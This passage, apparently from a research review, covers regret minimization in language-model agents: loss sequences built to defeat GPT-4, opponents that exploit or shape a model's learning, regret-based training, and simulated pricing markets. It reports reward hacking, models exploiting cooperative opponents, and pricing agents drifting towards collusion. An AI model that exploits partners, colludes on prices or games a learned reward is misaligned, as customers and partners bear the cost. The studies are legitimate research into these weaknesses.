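| Straight trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Wave-like trend | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Halving the average regret takes about six times as many rounds with an exponent of 0.6 and about a hundred times as many with 0.85. GPT-4o's exponents are all below 1, but three of them are close to 0.84, the exponent of the learner whose regret never vanishes, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4o's regret would vanish in a longer run.

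### Why a summary of the history can hurt

In the 500-round runs, the researchers saved money by showing GPT-4o only each action's total loss so far. Around the same time, other researchers found that summarizing the history was crucial when payoffs come from a fixed distribution. On one adversarial sequence, however, GPT-4 did much worse with a summary than with the full history.

In that sequence, action 1 has a loss of 10 in odd rounds and action 2 has a loss of 10 in even rounds. After a while the alternation stops, and action 1 has a loss of 10 in every round. GPT-4 had negative regret when given the full history, lower than that of both standard algorithms, but its regret was far higher than theirs when it was given only the totals.

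The totals don't show the order of the losses, so a learner that picks the action with the lower total fails in the same way as follow-the-leader. It picks action 2 in every even round, when that action loses 10, and faces a tie in every odd round. If it breaks ties at random, it loses 7.5 per round on average, compared with 5 for always playing either action and 0 for a learner that detects the alternation.

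### Two sequences that defeated GPT-4

GPT-4 also recognized the pattern in the simpler alternating sequence, on which follow-the-leader has high regret. Park and colleagues then made the pattern harder to predict. In the new sequence, one action has a loss between 9 and 10 while the other's loss shrinks towards zero over time, and the two actions swap roles every round. A model that always picks the action that did better in the previous round loses about 9.5 per round. Choosing each action with equal probability would have kept its regret close to zero.

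The last sequence reacts to the model. Once the model has stated its probabilities, the researchers assign a loss of 10 to the action it favours and 0 to the other. If the model gives its favourite a probability of $p$, it expects to lose $10p$. One of the two actions is the favourite in at most half the rounds, so always playing that action would have cost at most 5 per round. With $\bar p$ for the average probability that the model gives its favourite,

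$$\text{regret per round} \;\ge\; 10\left(\bar p - \tfrac12\right).$$

A model that puts an average of 80% probability on its favoured action has a regret of at least 3 per round, however long it plays. It can keep its regret low only by staying close to indifferent between actions. Exponential weights does this automatically, because each loss reduces the weight of the favoured action before it gets far ahead. On both sequences, neither test could rule out that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to time. In response, Park and colleagues proposed a way to train models directly on regret.

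The reactive sequence matters for manipulation because the adversary only needs to know which action the model is most likely to choose. A real opponent rarely sees a model's probabilities, but it can often estimate them by asking its own copy the same question many times. Low external regret protects a learner in zero-sum games, so a model whose regret stays high against this adversary lacks that protection.

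### Newer models on single decisions

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and most of the 2026 evidence comes from different tests. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures regret in single decisions by comparing a model's choice with the best choice given the correct probabilities. On simple problems, GPT-5.5 with a medium amount of reasoning had no regret. Without reasoning, it often failed to pick the best action even according to the probabilities it had reported. On harder problems, the regret of the strongest models came mainly from mistaken beliefs.

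These problems had no adversary, so the results don't show how GPT-5.5 would handle the reactive sequence. More reasoning can also reduce one kind of regret while increasing another. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) found that, in a simulated auction, GPT-5.4 lost fewer sales when it reasoned more but gave up more money by pricing too low.

Good results in famous games also need careful interpretation. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes models that play textbook games perfectly but do much worse on freshly generated ones.

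### Reasoning about the next move or the whole game

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) asks whether language models that play each other repeatedly will settle into a Nash equilibrium without special training. Kang calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it updates its beliefs about the other players' strategies by Bayes' rule and eventually plays almost optimally given those beliefs.

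Language models produce their answers partly at random, so Kang doesn't assume that they always choose the best action. The agent instead draws one hypothesis about its opponent, with a probability equal to its current belief in it, and plays the best response to that hypothesis for the rest of the game. If the beliefs are $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this costs the agent at most

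$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

compared with the best response to all its beliefs together. $D$ is the chance that two independent draws would disagree. It is 0.18 when the agent is 90% sure of one hypothesis and doubts between two, and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure. As evidence accumulates, the cost of acting on a single guess disappears. The theorem concludes that play eventually comes, and stays, as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game.

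Unlike a regret guarantee, which holds whatever the opponent does, Kang's result requires the opponent's true strategy to be on the agent's finite list and the evidence to rule out every alternative that would call for a different response. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an opponent that plans a manipulation missing from the list. It also excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the players have to be unpredictable.

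Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games:

- a coordination game in which each player prefers a different option
- the Prisoner's Dilemma
- a game between two firms that decide when to run promotions
- a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk
- a game between a seller who chooses the quality of a product and a buyer who can refuse it

Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. Kang compared three ways of using the model. In the first, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and responded to that. In the third, it inferred which strategy from a list the opponent was using for the whole game, and a procedure simulated possible responses and picked the best one.

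By rounds 190 to 200, both short-sighted and whole-game reasoning had reached some equilibrium in every run of all five games. Kang then set a harder test, in which the prompt described a cooperative strategy, such as cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and punishing a defection for three rounds, and told the agent to expect its opponent to follow it. Agents using whole-game reasoning kept to the cooperative path at least 99.5% of the time in every game, while agents using the other two methods never did. When the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, those using whole-game reasoning still kept to the path 73% to 79% of the time, compared with at most 15% for the others.

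As in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating adds to external regret. In Kang's version, two players who always cooperate each earn 3 per round and have an external regret of 2, while two who always defect earn nothing and have no external regret. The same model can therefore have low or high external regret depending on how far ahead someone makes it look, and here the players with higher regret get the better outcome.

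The experiment shows less about what the model would do unaided, because the prompt supplied the cooperative strategy and much of the planning took place outside the model. Cooperation also isn't always good for others. In the promotion game, the cooperative firms take turns running promotions instead of both running them every round, so their customers get half as many.

### Opponents that learn the model's habits

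Rock-paper-scissors, which Kang's theorem leaves out, is a natural test of whether an opponent can exploit a model. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) had four models play 300-round games against 15 simple programs. Some of these programs adapt by looking for patterns in the other player's moves and playing whatever beats the move they predict.

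Against the two hardest adaptive programs, human players and the open model GPT OSS 120B won less often than a random player would. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash won only slightly more often than a random player would, although anyone who worked out how the programs predict could have beaten them consistently.

Wang and colleagues also searched for short programs that reproduce each player's behaviour. The simplest programs that do this well for GPT-5.1 and Gemini track how the opponent's moves tend to follow one another, but treat the opponent as if it were not modelling them in return. If the models work like this, they resemble the backward-looking learners that a planning leader can manipulate. The models resisted the programs they played against in the experiment, but this is only partly reassuring because those programs predict the next move and do not plan a long deception.

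An agent can also be predictable because it can't randomize. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in a one-shot game where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. The matching player should choose "Top" half the time, however large its own prize for matching there, because it mixes only to keep the opponent guessing. With reasoning but no randomizer, all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time when that prize was eight times the base prize.

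An opponent who knows this can profit. In equilibrium, the opponent earns 1.5 times the base prize on average. An opponent who always chooses the other side against a model that plays Top 97% of the time earns 1.97 times the base prize, or about 31% more. The models may have understood the game. Foster read 16 of Gemma 4's replies, and in all of them the model worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single action anyway, in one case writing "But since I have to pick one."

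Access to a random number generator helped only when the models used it. An informed opponent could still gain about 4% to 14% over its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models, but it had no detectable gain against Haiku or Luna. Foster did not test the companies' strongest models.

This weakness also affects how to interpret the earlier regret measurements, because Park and colleagues scored the probabilities that a model stated, not the actions it would have taken. A model can state a low-regret policy and then act with high regret. When Foster told models to choose between two options with given unequal probabilities, the reasoning models picked the more likely option almost every time. When they saw their own past choices and had to choose each option with equal probability, five of the six switched options between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time. In a repeated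 matching game, an opponent who always expected a switch would win at least 80% of the rounds against these five.

Prompting can help too. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) tested a model against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs. The programs could see all past moves, but the model could not. They exploited its biases until it was given a prompt designed to make its choices follow the right probabilities.

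The most extreme exploitation comes from an opponent that shapes how a model learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used two copies of a small model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One copy updated its weights after each 20-round episode to increase its own reward, treating its opponent as part of a fixed environment. The other, called the shaper, updated only after five episodes, so it learned how its behaviour changed the first copy.

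| Game | Each player without a shaper | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then much less, held steady for a while and finally defected almost always. Its opponent kept cooperating. Defecting would have earned the opponent about 1 per round, roughly 0.9 more than it got, so its external regret was about 0.9 per round. A learner with vanishing external regret could not have kept cooperating like this, so a regret guarantee would have prevented the exploitation that ordinary reward training allowed.

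But in the Stag Hunt, where both players do best if they hunt stag together, the shaper's presence raised both players' average reward from 1.30 to 3.96. These results come from a very small model that kept learning from its opponent, whereas many deployed models don't update their weights during an interaction. Garcia Segura and colleagues also leave open whether larger models are easier or harder to shape.

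A model can earn less than others even when no opponent has trained against it. *When Agents Lie* (2026) placed models from different providers in groups of five and let them make announcements before playing. The models interpreted the announcements differently, which gave some of them higher payoffs from the start, and the gaps did not close over ten rounds.

### Inferring motives from regret

A regret measurement uses only an agent's actions and the payoffs of its options, so it can't distinguish a model trying to avoid regret from one trying to maximize reward or one copying people.

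Park and colleagues show how imitating human choices could alone produce low regret. Economists often model people as choosing the option that looks best after some random error. If the people who wrote a model's training text responded to their accumulated losses this way, a model that learned to predict their choices would add up past losses, add noise and pick the lowest total. This procedure is a no-regret algorithm called follow-the-perturbed-leader. The researchers prove a version of this result under assumptions about the training data, but they call the explanation hypothetical because companies haven't disclosed what data GPT-4 learned from. GPT-4's explanations of its choices often mention sums or averages and randomizing, which fits this account.

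Low external regret also doesn't show that a model will treat others well. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments in which Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did very badly in hostile settings. Returning a partner's cooperation adds to external regret, so ranking the models by external regret would put Gemini first.

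High regret is equally ambiguous. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers to read information about the game, such as the opponent's strategy, from the internal activations of three open models. The classifiers were more accurate than the models' verbal reports in four out of five comparisons. Acting optimally on the classifiers' readings would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. The models fell short partly because they favored certain action letters. A model can therefore have high regret because it fails to use information in its activations, rather than because it is generous or indifferent to reward, and its own explanation may not reveal the cause.

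## Training language models on regret instead of reward

Nobody trained the models in these tests to have low regret, but other researchers have tried training models this way. Most of their studies measure only how well a model performs a task. In several, regret ranks the model's behaviour exactly as reward would, so the choice between the two makes no difference.

### A training loss made from regret

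Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss. When researchers train a model on examples of good decisions, they usually need to label the correct action in each round. After finding sequences that defeated GPT-4, Park and colleagues proposed the regret loss, which needs no such labels. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, write it as

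$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[h(\text{Regret}_\phi)\right],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $h$ is a convex function such as the square, and the average runs over randomly generated problems. For each problem, the training program draws a loss for every action in every round. The model goes through the rounds, sees the past losses each time, and gives a probability for each action. The program then finds the best single action by adding up the losses it drew, computes the model's external regret, and adjusts the parameters to reduce $h$ of that regret.

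Both papers analyse a tiny model with one layer of self-attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from earlier in their input. Park and colleagues prove that minimizing the regret loss can turn such a model into follow-the-regularized-leader, a standard no-regret algorithm. Their proof covers decisions that are points in a ball, and it adjusts the model's output after training. Park and Ozdaglar extend the analysis to probabilities over actions. In the solution they find, the model gives each action a probability proportional to

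$$e^{-k \,\times\, \text{(the action's total past loss)}},$$

where $k$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the number of rounds $T$ grows. This is exponential weights in different notation.

They prove only that this solution is a stationary point, where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss to first order, so training might end up elsewhere. In three training runs from random starting points, with three actions and 20 rounds, it ended up close to this solution. Matching exponential weights would have required moving an average of 2.7% of the model's probability to other actions. Models with two and four layers also learned from experience. On sequences where one action was better, their total regret after 20 rounds was about 4.4 and 4.3, compared with 7.0 for choosing evenly among the actions.

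### Why squaring the regret matters

In Park and Ozdaglar's theorem, every loss is an independent random draw with an average of zero. No action is better than another, so every strategy has the same expected reward and expected regret. A model trained to maximize reward would learn nothing from these problems, but one trained to minimize squared regret does learn from them.

Suppose that in each of two rounds, a fair coin flip decides which of two actions loses 1. The model chooses each action with probability $1/2$ in the first round. In the second, it gives probability $q$ to the action that didn't lose in the first.

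| Action that loses in round 2 | Model's expected total loss | Loss of the best fixed action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same one as in round 1 | $1.5 - q$ | 0 | $1.5 - q$ |
| the other one | $0.5 + q$ | 1 | $q - 0.5$ |

The average regret is 0.5 for every $q$, but the average squared regret is 0.5 if the model ignores the first round ($q = 0.5$) and 0.25 if it always chooses the action that did better ($q = 1$). In longer sequences, favoring the leading action too strongly raises the squared regret by making the model's own total more variable, so the best $k$ balances the two effects.

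The regret loss therefore differs from reward maximization because $h$ gives extra weight to large shortfalls. A steeper $h$ would bring training closer to the minimax regret rule. This weighting encourages caution about falling short of the best action, which is different from caution about disasters, and neither paper tested whether it makes models cautious about disasters. There is a little evidence on manipulation. Park and colleagues report that the regret loss helped on the sequences where GPT-4 had failed, one of which reacts to the model's choices. But the models they trained with this loss were small and worked with numbers instead of language.

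### Training for low swap regret

Park and Ozdaglar also introduce a swap-regret loss. Their network for this loss incorporates Blum and Mansour's construction, with one attention head (a parallel copy of the attention mechanism) for each action. They prove that at one stationary point of the loss, the network reproduces Blum and Mansour's algorithm exactly.

If every player in a repeated game uses a network with exactly those parameters, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, whereas the ordinary regret loss leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. A network that matched the algorithm exactly would also have the algorithm's protection against leaders who try to earn more than the Stackelberg value. But the paper doesn't prove that training reaches these parameters. Its proof assumes normally distributed losses and a model that sees the loss of every action, and the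 right $k$ depends on the length of the game. The paper leaves tests on language models to future work.

The researchers trained the network from random starting points and had copies play a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors for 20 rounds. A player could have gained at most 0.063 per round by replacing one action with another, close to the 0.062 of Blum and Mansour's algorithm and well below the 0.111 of even play. If a player could replace every action at once, the possible gain rose to 0.096. In training, each head received losses at full size, but in the game its losses were multiplied by the probability of its action. The researchers corrected for this by hand, multiplying the heads' learning rate by the number of actions. Without this correction, the possible gain from a single replacement was 0.097, not much better than even play.

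The game is zero-sum, so low external regret would already protect a player from a manipulative leader. The experiment measured closeness to equilibrium and included no such leader.

### Fine-tuning on the runs with the lowest regret

The regret loss is hard to apply to a language model, because the model writes its decision as text, one randomly sampled piece at a time. A training program can compute the regret of the finished decisions but can't easily trace it back through the sampled words. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, avoid the problem with a method they call Iterative Regret-Minimization Fine-Tuning, or Iterative RMFT:

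1. Create a set of decision problems in words, each with its own rewards. In one, a start-up chooses between selling its software by subscription, by one-time purchase or with a free basic version.
2. Have the model play each problem several times, writing out its reasoning in every round.
3. Compute the regret of each run and keep the run with the lowest.
4. Fine-tune the model to reproduce the runs it kept, reasoning included, and start again.

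The rewards are unrelated to the story, so the model can't guess the best option from the text. The team trained three small open models on 100 problems with ten runs each and repeated the cycle three times. For GPT-4o mini, they used 200 problems with five runs each and repeated the cycle five times through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They estimated the cost at about $0.5\,T^2$ dollars for $T$ rounds, or roughly 310 dollars for 25 rounds.

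The next table gives total regret in problems where the model saw every option's reward after each round. Rewards ranged from 0 to 10. The researchers trained Gemma-2-9b on 25 rounds and tested it on 50, and trained GPT-4o mini on 15 and tested it on 25. The last column gives the regret of follow-the-regularized-leader.

| Model and type of reward | Average before | Average after | Largest before | Largest after | Largest, standard algorithm |
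|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Gaussian | 20.6 | 20.5 | 137 | 93 | 50 |
| Gemma, uniform | 28.5 | 12.1 | 227 | 122 | 55 |
| Gemma, wave-like | 18.0 | 13.3 | 187 | 140 | 54 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gaussian | 27.4 | 25.6 | 57 | 53 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini, uniform | 22.3 | 17.1 | 71 | 40 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini, wave-like | 11.2 | 9.8 | 41 | 40 | 38 |

Training lowered the average regret in every row, though only negligibly for Gemma with Gaussian rewards. The largest regret, which matters more for caution, also fell, but Gemma's worst run after training still had about two to two and a half times the regret of the standard algorithm's worst run.

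The evidence is weaker for bandit problems, where the model sees only the reward of the option it chose. The largest regret fell from 195 to 172 for Gemma, from 228 to 187 for Qwen3-8B and from 173 to 144 for GPT-4o mini. But when the researchers tested whether regret was lower overall after training, the p-values were 0.28, 0.28 and 0.09, so chance could explain the differences.

Results were also mixed when the rewards drifted over time. One measure was the share of runs in which GPT-4o mini never chose the best option in the last 2% of rounds. With five options, this share fell from 32% to 18%. With three, it stayed at 22% in one test and rose from 18% to 22% in another.

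Park, Chen and colleagues also prove that training a one-layer model to imitate the choice that turns out best in hindsight can produce the follow-the-regularized-leader algorithm. During a run, the best choice still depends on future rewards, so the closest the model can get is a hedged choice based on the rewards so far.

### When ranking by regret differs from ranking by reward

When a problem's rewards are fixed in advance, the best single option earns the same total in every run, so the run with the lowest regret also has the highest reward. A designer would therefore train the model on the same text whether they kept the lowest-regret run of each problem or the highest-reward run.

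Park, Chen and colleagues argue that maximizing total reward isn't generally the same as minimizing regret, so they question whether reward-based fine-tuning would work when an adversary picks the rewards or when the rewards drift. In an appendix, they concede that ranking by total reward is enough for bandit problems with stable average rewards. The same should be true of their other training problems, because none of the rewards they used to train language models depended on the model's choices. Even for drifting rewards, where they measure regret against the best option in each round, the total reward of those best options is the same for every run on the same rewards.

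Ranking runs by regret instead of reward can change which ones are selected when a designer picks the best from a mixed pool of problems. Suppose every option in one problem gives a reward of about 9 per round, while the best option in another gives 2. Ranking by reward would fill the training set with runs of the first problem, including those where the model chose carelessly. Ranking by regret corrects for this, but Iterative RMFT doesn't need it because it picks the best run separately for each problem.

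The two objectives differ more when other players react to the agent's moves. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma against Tit-for-Tat, constant cooperation earns more, but constant defection has less external regret. Choosing runs by reward would therefore train the model to cooperate, while choosing them by external regret would train it to defect. This case supports the claim that the objectives differ, but here regret training makes the agent a worse partner.

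The team tested one small numerical model against a three-action version of the reactive opponent that had defeated GPT-4. Its training had not included this opponent. The model's regret grew by about 0.43 per round, compared with 3.33 before training and 6.67 for follow-the-leader. This is some evidence that the trained model can resist a simple manipulator. The team describes testing the language models on random and alternating rewards, but not against this opponent.

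### Regret as a steadier reward signal

Even when regret doesn't change the goal, it can make learning easier. In a bandit problem, a good choice may pay badly by chance, so the reward is a noisy signal. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained two small Qwen 2.5 models by reinforcement learning, either on the rewards themselves or on a score made from regret:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mu^* - \mu_a}{\mu^* - \mu_{\min}}.$$

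Here $\mu_a$ is the average payoff of the chosen option, and $\mu^*$ and $\mu_{\min}$ are those of the best and worst options. The score depends on the quality of the choice, not luck. Using this score made training more efficient when rewards were very noisy. Chen and colleagues say that in theory it doesn't change the best policy.

That is true of subtracting the best payoff, but dividing by the range can change which policy is best if the agent doesn't yet know which problem it faces. Suppose a risky option pays 1 in 90% of problems and −100 in the rest, while a safe option always pays 0. For a single choice, the risky option's expected reward is −9.1. The rescaled score gives the better option 1 and the worse option 0 in every problem, so the risky option averages 0.9 and the safe one 0.1. An agent trained on this score would take the risk. The bandits in the experiment had no rare disasters,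 but a designer who cares about caution shouldn't rescale regret this way.

The trained models had about as little regret as standard bandit algorithms, including on runs six times as long as those in training. They did this partly by becoming greedier, which made them more likely than the untrained models to give up on the best option early and never return to it. Some models learned to imitate UCB, a standard algorithm that favours options it has tried less often. They did better than UCB on average because they gave up on some options sooner. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against judging an agent by average regret alone. Their study does measure a kind of worst case, but by "catastrophic failure" they mean a missed opportunity rather than harm to anyone.

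### What fine-tuning on reward changes

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied why language models choose badly in bandit problems and then fine-tuned them on ordinary reward. They found three weaknesses in Google's Gemma 2 models:

- *Greediness.* With ten options and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried only 40% of the options, and the two larger ones tried 65%. They settled early on the best of the few they had tried.
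- *Copying.* The smallest model tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action paid badly. It did so 96% of the time in one test, compared with 14% for the largest model.
- *Failing to act on what it had worked out.* The researchers asked the largest model to calculate which option UCB would choose and then to choose it. The calculation was right 87% of the time. But even after a correct calculation, the model more often picked the best option it had already tried (58% of cases) than the one it had calculated (21%).

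After reinforcement learning on its own written reasoning, the smallest model tried about half of the options, 12 percentage points more than before. This share fell early in training before it rose. Copying fell from 70% to 35% when an action had appeared up to ten times in a row, but stayed high after longer repetitions. Regret fell for both trained models, although the training signal was reward. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training also narrowed the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. But they measured that gap in the largest model and fine-tuned the two smaller ones, so the lower regret is only indirect evidence for their conclusion.

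Adding 1 to the reward whenever the model tried a new option had a larger effect on exploration. It raised the share of options the model tried from 50% to 70% and lowered regret further. Trying every option once at the start also helped a lot, which suggests that the models could use information well but didn't explore enough to gather it.

Reward training made Schmied's model explore more and Chen's models explore less, so the objective alone doesn't determine how a model's exploration will change. More exploration isn't necessarily safer, because an agent shouldn't try every option when some mistakes are irreversible. Schmied and colleagues also tested their models at tic-tac-toe, where the smallest one learned to draw against a strong program. Like the bandit results, this measures task performance, not whether the models exploit others.

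### Regret as a model of human judgments

Regret enters training in a different way when people compare examples of an agent's behaviour. Developers use such comparisons to learn a reward function and then train the agent to maximize it. They usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one closer to the best possible decisions. If actions have predictable effects, they define a clip's regret as

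$$V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\right],$$

where $V^*$ is the most the agent could still earn from a given point. The probability that a person prefers one clip depends on how much lower its regret is.

Their example is a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. With illustrative numbers, the two models of preference disagree:

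| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best possible from the start | Best possible from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who assumes that people judge clips by total reward will misread someone who prefers the second clip, and may conclude that the person likes scrapes.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret would reveal a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, while comparisons based on total reward may not. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Changing it to +1 adds the same amount to all clips of equal length, so comparisons between them stay the same. But an agent maximizing the new reward would avoid the goal forever. In a grid world with human volunteers, the regret model predicted people's choices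 better than the total-reward model and led to agents that behaved more as people wanted.

This is the most relevant of these studies to reward hacking, because a more accurate reward function leaves less for an agent to exploit. But the agent still maximizes reward, and its designer uses regret only to interpret the feedback. The two models of feedback also agree for most comparisons of chatbot answers. Knox and colleagues note that the models agree when both clips start from the same point, run to the end and contain no actions with random effects. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions.

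The models can still give different results for unfinished answers, such as the early steps of a mathematical solution. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply regret to these unfinished answers with a method called RePO. They score a step by comparing the best achievable result before it with the result expected if the language model that wrote the step also finishes the solution. Suppose the best possible continuation succeeds 90% of the time both before and after a step, but the language model that wrote the step would succeed only 60% of the time from there. If we leave out a penalty term, the step has a regret of zero in Knox's model and 0.3 in RePO.

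RePO builds on direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. RePO adds a term to that method's score to correct for how far the model's later steps are likely to depart from the best policy.

Kim and colleagues describe their method as minimizing regret instead of maximizing reward, but by maximizing reward they mean judging each step by its immediate reward. A reward maximizer in the usual sense also counts later rewards. In their own equations, the best policy maximizes expected total reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. They also point out that their definition of regret differs from the usual one in online learning. RePO improved results on mathematics problems and human preference data, both of which measure task performance.

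Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization For Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, address reward hacking more directly. They start from the premise that a learned reward is a stand-in for what people value, so the measured reward can keep rising after the true quality of a model's answers starts to fall. They therefore minimize worst-case regret over distributions close to the estimated one, much as the earlier methods guarded against the worst of several candidate rewards.

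### Protecting the weakest data source

Developers train language models on a mixture of sources, such as mathematics, code and general instructions, and a model can improve on average while staying weak on one of them. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, train on whichever source the model currently does worst on. Their algorithm keeps a running average of each source's recent loss and adds a bonus that grows the longer the source goes unused, since old measurements become unreliable as the model changes. At each step, it updates the model on a batch from the source with the highest total.

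If $\mu^k(\theta_t)$ is the loss on source $k$ at step $t$, they define regret as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_k \mu^k(\theta_t) \;-\; T\,\min_\theta \max_k \mu^k(\theta).$$

The second term doesn't depend on what the algorithm does, so minimizing this regret means minimizing the loss on the worst source, which is Wald's maximin rule despite the name. Savage's minimax regret rule compares each source with the best result possible on that source. Suppose no model can get above 30% on a hard source or 95% on an easy one. One model scores 30% on the hard source and 60% on the easy one, and another scores 28% and 95%. Wald's rule favors the first model because its worst score is higher, 30% against 28%. Savage's rule favors the second because it falls at most 2 points short of the best possible score, while the first falls 35 points short on the easy source.

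The experiments show a milder version of this trade-off. The comparison is with drawing evenly from all sources.

| Model and training method | Worst source, even | Worst source, new method | Average, even | Average, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, example answers | 27.15 | 28.52 | 39.36 | 37.89 |
| Llama3.1-8B, example answers | 22.07 | 24.22 | 25.98 | 25.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, preferences | 76.76 | 79.33 | 80.53 | 81.59 |
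| Llama3.2-3B, preferences | 73.79 | 77.42 | 81.06 | 81.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 18.89 | 21.81 | 28.98 | 28.74 |
| GLM4-9B, reinforcement learning | 77.91 | 84.88 | 84.08 | 87.74 |

The first row averages two tests, mathematics and instruction following, so the better score must have fallen from 51.57 to 47.26, while the worse score rose by 1.4 points. In three of the other rows, however, both the worst source and the average improved, so protecting the weakest source doesn't always reduce overall performance.

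Another method, AutoMixAlign, is closer to Savage's rule. It compares the model's loss on each source with that of a specialist model trained for that source. One version beat the new method on Qwen2.5-3B, scoring 80.25 on the worst source and 82.35 on average, and nearly matched it on Llama3.2-3B. But AutoMixAlign requires training a specialist for every source first, whereas the new method adds almost no time to each training step.

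Zang and colleagues prove that their method's regret per step over $T$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. The proof assumes a convex loss, which language models don't have. The data sources they tested covered mathematics, general instructions, code, languages, science, puzzles and common sense, and their experiments measured only accuracy. The method could matter for safety if one of the sources consisted of examples of safe behaviour, because training would then return to those examples whenever the model was doing worst on them.

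## Simulated markets with pricing agents

Most of the training studies measured only how well a model did its task. Simulated markets also show what an agent's choices cost other people, because customers pay the prices the agents set, while the agents are rewarded only for profit. Researchers have tested both reward maximizers and no-regret learners in these markets.

### A market with two sellers

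Many of the experiments use a duopoly, a market with two sellers, from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each seller makes a slightly different product at a cost of 1 per unit, and both set their prices at the same time. The share of customers who buy from seller $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1},$$

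where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the prices and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing.

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, and the monopoly price is the one that maximizes the sellers' joint profit. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, calculates them as 1.473 and 1.925. With 100 potential customers, the formula gives these results:

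| Prices | Sales | Customers who buy nothing | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 47 and 47 | 6 | 22.3 and 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 36 and 36 | 27 | 33.7 and 33.7 |
| One cuts to 1.65 | 63 and 21 | 16 | 41.2 and 19.5 |

At the monopoly price, a seller gains about 7.4 in one period by cutting its price to 1.65. If the cut leads to a period of competitive prices, the seller loses 11.4, so even a short price war can deter the cut. External regret does not include this later loss. This regret is about 7.4 per period at the monopoly price and zero at the competitive price, so minimizing it pushes sellers to compete, as it pushed players to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

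Most studies report an index of prices or profits on which 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) notes that the monopoly price is infinite if customers must buy something. Models of that kind therefore need a price ceiling.

### Q-learners that punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each period it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward $r$ it received plus the best value it expects from the next state $s'$:

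$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\delta$ is the weight on future reward. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries a random one. Here an action is one of 15 prices and the state is the pair of prices from the last period, so an agent can learn to respond to a price cut.

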